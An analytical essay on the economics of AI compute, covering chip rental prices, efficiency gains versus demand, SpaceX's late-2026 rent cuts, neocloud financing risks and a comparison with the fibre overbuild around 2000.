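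Data centres could sit partly empty even if the growing-returns view is right. If customers put the whole efficiency gain into better models but spend no more than before, they still occupy only 100 of the 340. And even if each customer's needs are fixed, ten times as many customers would fill the data centres.

In practice, owners would lower their rents before they let most of their chips sit idle. The earlier model shows by how much, if capacity grows 3.4x, efficiency improves 3x and rents adjust until customers take all the chips. Market growth here means new demand that would have come at any price:

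| Elasticity | Rent after a year with no market growth (1 before) | Market growth needed to keep the rent at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | falls to running costs | 10.2x |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 5.9x |
| 1 | 0.29 | 3.4x |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 2.0x |
| 1.9 | 0.88 | 1.3x |

Even at an elasticity of 1.5, where efficiency gains raise demand for chips, rents fall by a third unless the market also grows. At an elasticity of 0.5, rents stay the same if the market grows sixfold.

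### Was there a compute crunch?

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated how fast the supply of AI compute was growing compared with demand. It calculated how many tokens per second the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of all AI compute, could produce running Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6.

A model first reads the whole prompt at once, and the chips' arithmetic speed determines how long this takes. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Each step requires fetching about 500 gigabytes of model parameters from memory, so memory speed matters more. Serving hundreds of users together lets them share each fetch. Epoch AI calculated the time for both stages and adjusted the result to fit 111 real tests, which implied that chips reach about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

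The answer depends heavily on prompt length. The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000, which are common in long coding sessions. Epoch AI estimated demand at current prices at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The top figure assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use $300 worth a day, the reported limit for some Apple engineers.

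Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4x a year, close to the 3.3x that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives for world AI compute since 2022. Token use at Google and across all providers was growing about 10x a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply grows 2.9x a year, but the starting levels are too uncertain to say when demand overtakes supply. Estimates of initial demand ranged from eight times supply, using long prompts and the highest demand estimate, to 1% of supply, using short prompts and the lowest, in which case demand would need more than four years to catch up.

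The two growth rates also measure different things. The supply estimate is for one model of fixed size, while the tokens people bought came from a changing mix of models whose sizes Epoch AI doesn't know. If the average token needed a third as much compute after a year, ten times as many tokens would need 3.3 times as much compute, which almost exactly matches the growth in supply. The figures are therefore compatible with either a severe shortage or none. Epoch AI acknowledges its comparison leaves out efficiency gains and calls its estimates highly uncertain.

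Capacity for agent work was growing faster still, at 4.6x a year, as Li reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November. If an unchanged agent workload needed a third as much compute after a year, it would occupy only 7% of capacity, and agents would have to do about 14 times as much work to fill the rest. This calculation overstates the problem if part of the 4.6x came from better serving software, because it would count that improvement twice.

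### Chip rents after DeepSeek

Rents are a better test than token counts of whether efficiency gains reduce demand for chips, because lower demand should make chips cheaper to rent. SemiAnalysis explains that companies renting out chips on demand post a fixed price and rarely change it, so the share of chips in use is a better measure of demand in that market. Most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts, and prices for one-year contracts respond most quickly to a shortage. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 companies about these contracts each month.

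SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range of rents for an H100 on a one-year contract, leaving out the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market:

| Period | Rent per hour |
|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $2.50–3.10 |
| October–December 2024 | $1.90–2.10 |
| January–March 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 |
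| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 |

The middle of the range of rents fell by 29% during 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, and by less than 3% in the six months after. DeepSeek's methods may have reduced demand in some places and raised it in others, but these rents did not collapse as investors had feared in January 2025. They fell another 13% by October, as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips became available and owners with spare capacity competed for customers.

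H100 rental prices then rose by almost 40% in five months. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s to rent, and heard of owners renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had charged two or three years before. Most people in the industry had expected prices to fall, because Blackwell chips do the same work much more cheaply. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwell chips running the leading models in 2026 produced up to 30 times as many tokens per second as the H100's generation had a year earlier. If customers had wanted a fixed number of tokens, a gain that large would have made H100s almost worthless.

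More demand was only part of the reason. Memory chips had become four to five times as expensive in a year, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-centre operators delayed or cancelled projects. AI labs also renewed the leases on their old H100s, which kept those chips off the market. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market too, since it sells rental data and helps labs find chips. But the founder of Silicon Data, a competing data company, described the same reversal in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*. She said rents fell for all chips in 2025 and rose 15–20% early in 2026.

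### The rent cuts of November 2026

Chip rents were still rising in early autumn. 资本记事 reports that a B200, a Blackwell chip, cost 48% more to rent in late November than in late August, according to the data company Ornn's index of actual transactions. The average price of Anthropic's tokens roughly halved over the same period. Token prices can fall while chip rents rise if each token needs less compute, or if customers have moved to smaller models.

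Then SpaceX, which owns xAI's data centres and rents out much of their capacity, cut its prices. According to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), SemiAnalysis told clients in late November that SpaceX had reduced rents for small groups of Blackwell chips by up to 35%. The hourly rent fell from $15.00–15.50 to $10–12, about what large customers paid. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip.

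Ornn's index fell as well. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35%* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) reports that the B200 was down 9% from its peak in early November, the H200 down 16%, and the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, down 24% from its October peak. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply".

New supply explains these reports at least as well as a drop in customers' need for compute does. SpaceX expects large numbers of Nvidia's next-generation chips in 2027 and rents out most of its capacity on short contracts, so it has good reason to find renters for its existing chips early. Michael Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, suggests that American curbs on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may also free up capacity for other customers.

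Rental prices for different chips also suggest a surplus of one kind of chip more than a general fall in demand. A software improvement that reduced the need for compute should lower the rent of every chip, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November the B200, H100 and H200 all became more expensive while the B300's rent kept falling. One week of prices is limited evidence, however.

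SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says the average price his company charges to rent out GPUs is rising. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), he said that groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some closely connected clusters were getting more expensive. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but this split is plausible. Small customers had been paying extra because chips were so hard to find, and that premium would be the first to disappear as supply caught up.

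Anthropic's decision about the H200s is also ambiguous, because a lab would return its oldest chips first whether it needed less compute or was growing and had better chips on order. SpaceX is offering the H200s from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, which would bring in $2.2 billion a year. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁* (2026) reports that Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach $3.1 billion a *month* from December, once SpaceX has delivered everything in the contract. According to the same report, an Anthropic executive said the arrangement won't last beyond the middle of 2027, while Musk said Anthropic will very likely rent far more. Anthropic's total capacity next summer will be better evidence of whether its demand has slowed than either statement.

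### How far rents would have to fall

Rents would have to fall by about 80% from their late-November level before a new site stopped repaying its investment. SemiAnalysis calculates that a one-gigawatt data centre full of GB300 chips takes in about $12 billion a year if each chip rents for $3 an hour, or $4 billion for every dollar of hourly rent. The typical one-gigawatt site described earlier needs $8.5 billion a year to break even, or a little over $2 an hour per chip. In late November a B300 rented for about $10.85 an hour. A site that earned that rent for a full year would take in more than it had cost to build.

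Few owners earn close to that much, however. They rent most large clusters to AI labs on long contracts, often at much lower prices than new customers were paying in November. The site's cost is also an average from before some of the increases in server prices. And a data centre that opens in two years will earn whatever the market rent is then.

When a site opens could matter more than how well its owner judges demand. Suppose rents start at $10.85 an hour at the end of 2026 and halve every year. A site that opens immediately earns an average of $4.20 an hour over five years, twice what it needs. One that opens two years later averages $1.05, half what it needs, even though it is just as good and customers might be using far more AI by then.

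The labs that rent the chips can afford high rents as long as their own prices don't fall. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s by selling tokens to software developers. The estimate uses the labs' prices at the time and assumes that customers would buy all the tokens. If customers paid half as much per token, revenue would halve unless the chips produced more tokens.

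### Who can lose while demand grows

Slower demand would most obviously hurt owners of older chips. An H200 has the same rated computing speed as an H100 but more memory, and in late November it rented for $6.53 an hour. A B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, rented for $9.07. If a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, customers were paying $3.63 per H100-equivalent on the B200 and $6.53 on the H200. They would pay more for the older chip only if they couldn't get enough new ones or if the older one suited their software. If the H200's price per unit of computing fell to match the B200's, its rent would drop by 44%, even with no fall in demand. The H200's extra memory should preserve some of the difference.

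A data centre can also be unsuitable for the work that customers want. xAI built Colossus 1, a large site in Memphis, to train its Grok models. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that the site mixed several generations of Nvidia chips and had network delays, which made it poorly suited to training. A training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so a slow connection can delay all of them. SpaceX found a tenant in Anthropic because compute was scarce, but in a weaker market it might have had to accept a much lower rent. A site built to serve users may be unable to train a frontier model, while one built for training can usually do both, although serving users doesn't require its expensive networking.

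Companies that borrow to buy chips and rent them out on short contracts are probably the most exposed. These are mostly "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. In the spring, SemiAnalysis thought that owners with short contracts and many H100s would benefit most from higher rents, because they could soon start charging them. Short contracts also mean that these owners' income falls first when rents drop.

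Lenders can turn a moderate fall in rents into a bankruptcy. 资本记事 reports that some have reduced the amount they will lend against chips from 80% of the chips' value to 50%. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan and has paid the loan down to $60 million when it needs to refinance. If lower rents have cut the chips' value to $75 million, a lender with a 50% limit will offer only $37.5 million, and the company has to find the other $22.5 million in cash. It could fail even with every chip rented out. The chips would then go to a new owner who paid less for them and could rent them out for less, so the original investors would lose their money while the compute stayed in use.

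Long leases move the risk of excess capacity from the owner to the tenant. A lab that has promised to pay for five years must keep paying even if better methods leave it with too many chips. The owner's protection depends on when the tenant can leave. Google's lease with SpaceX, at $920 million a month, runs until June 2029, but Anthropic can leave its much larger one at 90 days' notice from early 2027. SpaceX therefore carries most of the risk that Anthropic won't need the capacity, and Anthropic provided almost a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

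### Why a capped need might strand little at first

When customers can't get all the compute they want, an efficiency gain first goes toward meeting that unmet demand. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic limited use at busy times and encouraged customers to work at other times. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were worried enough about later shortages to pay more than the current rent to reserve future capacity.

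Suppose customers want 300 chips at the going rent but only 100 exist. If their needs are fixed and a new method cuts the compute per task to a third, demand falls to 100 chips, and every chip stays busy.

Supply is growing too fast for this protection to last long. If capacity rises 3.4x a year and efficiency 3x, a queue that long would disappear in under six months, and rents might then fall quickly. In the spring, SemiAnalysis expected rents to keep climbing because demand for AI was "relatively inelastic (for now)". But inelastic demand also makes rents fall steeply once supply exceeds demand, as the 0.5 row of the table above shows.

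### When the money runs out

Labs may also stop adding compute because nobody will pay for it, even if the labs would use more and chip makers could supply it. Epoch AI expects this limit to become important within a few years.

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world has, by taking a larger share of the total. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. From then on, their compute can't grow much faster than the world's supply.

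To keep growing 4x a year at that point, the labs would need the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. AI capital spending might be $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI were making the economy grow much faster. Otherwise the labs' compute growth has to slow, however much customers want better models. Their compute would still grow, because even steady spending adds chips every year.

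Lenders could impose a limit sooner. Many loans for AI data centres rely on a large cloud company to sign the lease and pass the compute on to a lab, so that the lender doesn't depend on the lab's credit. SemiAnalysis warns that if lenders insist on this arrangement, projects will stop once the cloud companies can give no more guarantees. It adds that most banks still know little about the market for AI compute. In the month to late November, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell by more than 30% and IREN's fell by 40%, which makes it harder for these companies to raise money by selling shares. But share prices are a poor guide to rents, since these shares were also weak in the spring, when rents were rising.

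A shortage of money can push rents for equipment that is already running in either direction. It supports rents by preventing new data centres from competing for customers, but it lowers them if the labs themselves run short and give up leases. Rents would probably fall first, because a lab with a 90-day exit clause can leave while chips ordered the year before are still arriving.

### The fibre built around 2000

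Telecoms companies made a similar mistake in the late 1990s, when they laid optical fibre across the United States in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was doubling about once a year. Over four years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000.

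The belief had some basis, since traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, as the public discovered the web. That is roughly tenfold growth a year, and builders mistook about two years of it for a permanent trend. The tenfold growth in AI tokens that Epoch AI used in May 2026 also comes from a short record. If it slowed to threefold while the compute needed per token kept falling to a third each year, demand for compute would stop growing, even though token use would still be tripling every year.

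New, more efficient transmission equipment made the surplus of fibre much worse by sending dozens of signals down one fibre at once, each in a different colour of light. If the equipment doubles what a fibre can carry each year and traffic also doubles, the network never needs another fibre. Most of the new fibres stayed unused, and several of the companies that laid them went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002. Yet Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) found that traffic was still roughly doubling every year.

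The comparison with AI is imperfect. Much of the new fibre never carried any traffic, whereas customers were competing for every available AI chip in early 2026. Digging the trench was the expensive part of a fibre network, so builders added many spare fibres at little extra cost. Chips make up much of the cost of an AI data centre, so companies are less likely to buy spare ones. Extra fibre capacity eventually made video possible, but it didn't improve the messages the fibre carried. A lab with spare chips can use them to train a better model, which may attract the customers it lacks.

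Chips also age much faster than fibre. A fibre laid in 2000 could still be useful twenty years later, so investors who bought bankrupt networks cheaply could wait for traffic to grow. An AI chip left idle for five years would be close to worthless, because newer chips would do the same work for a fraction of the cost. An owner of surplus chips therefore has to rent them out at whatever price the market offers, and can hold only the building and its power connection until demand returns.
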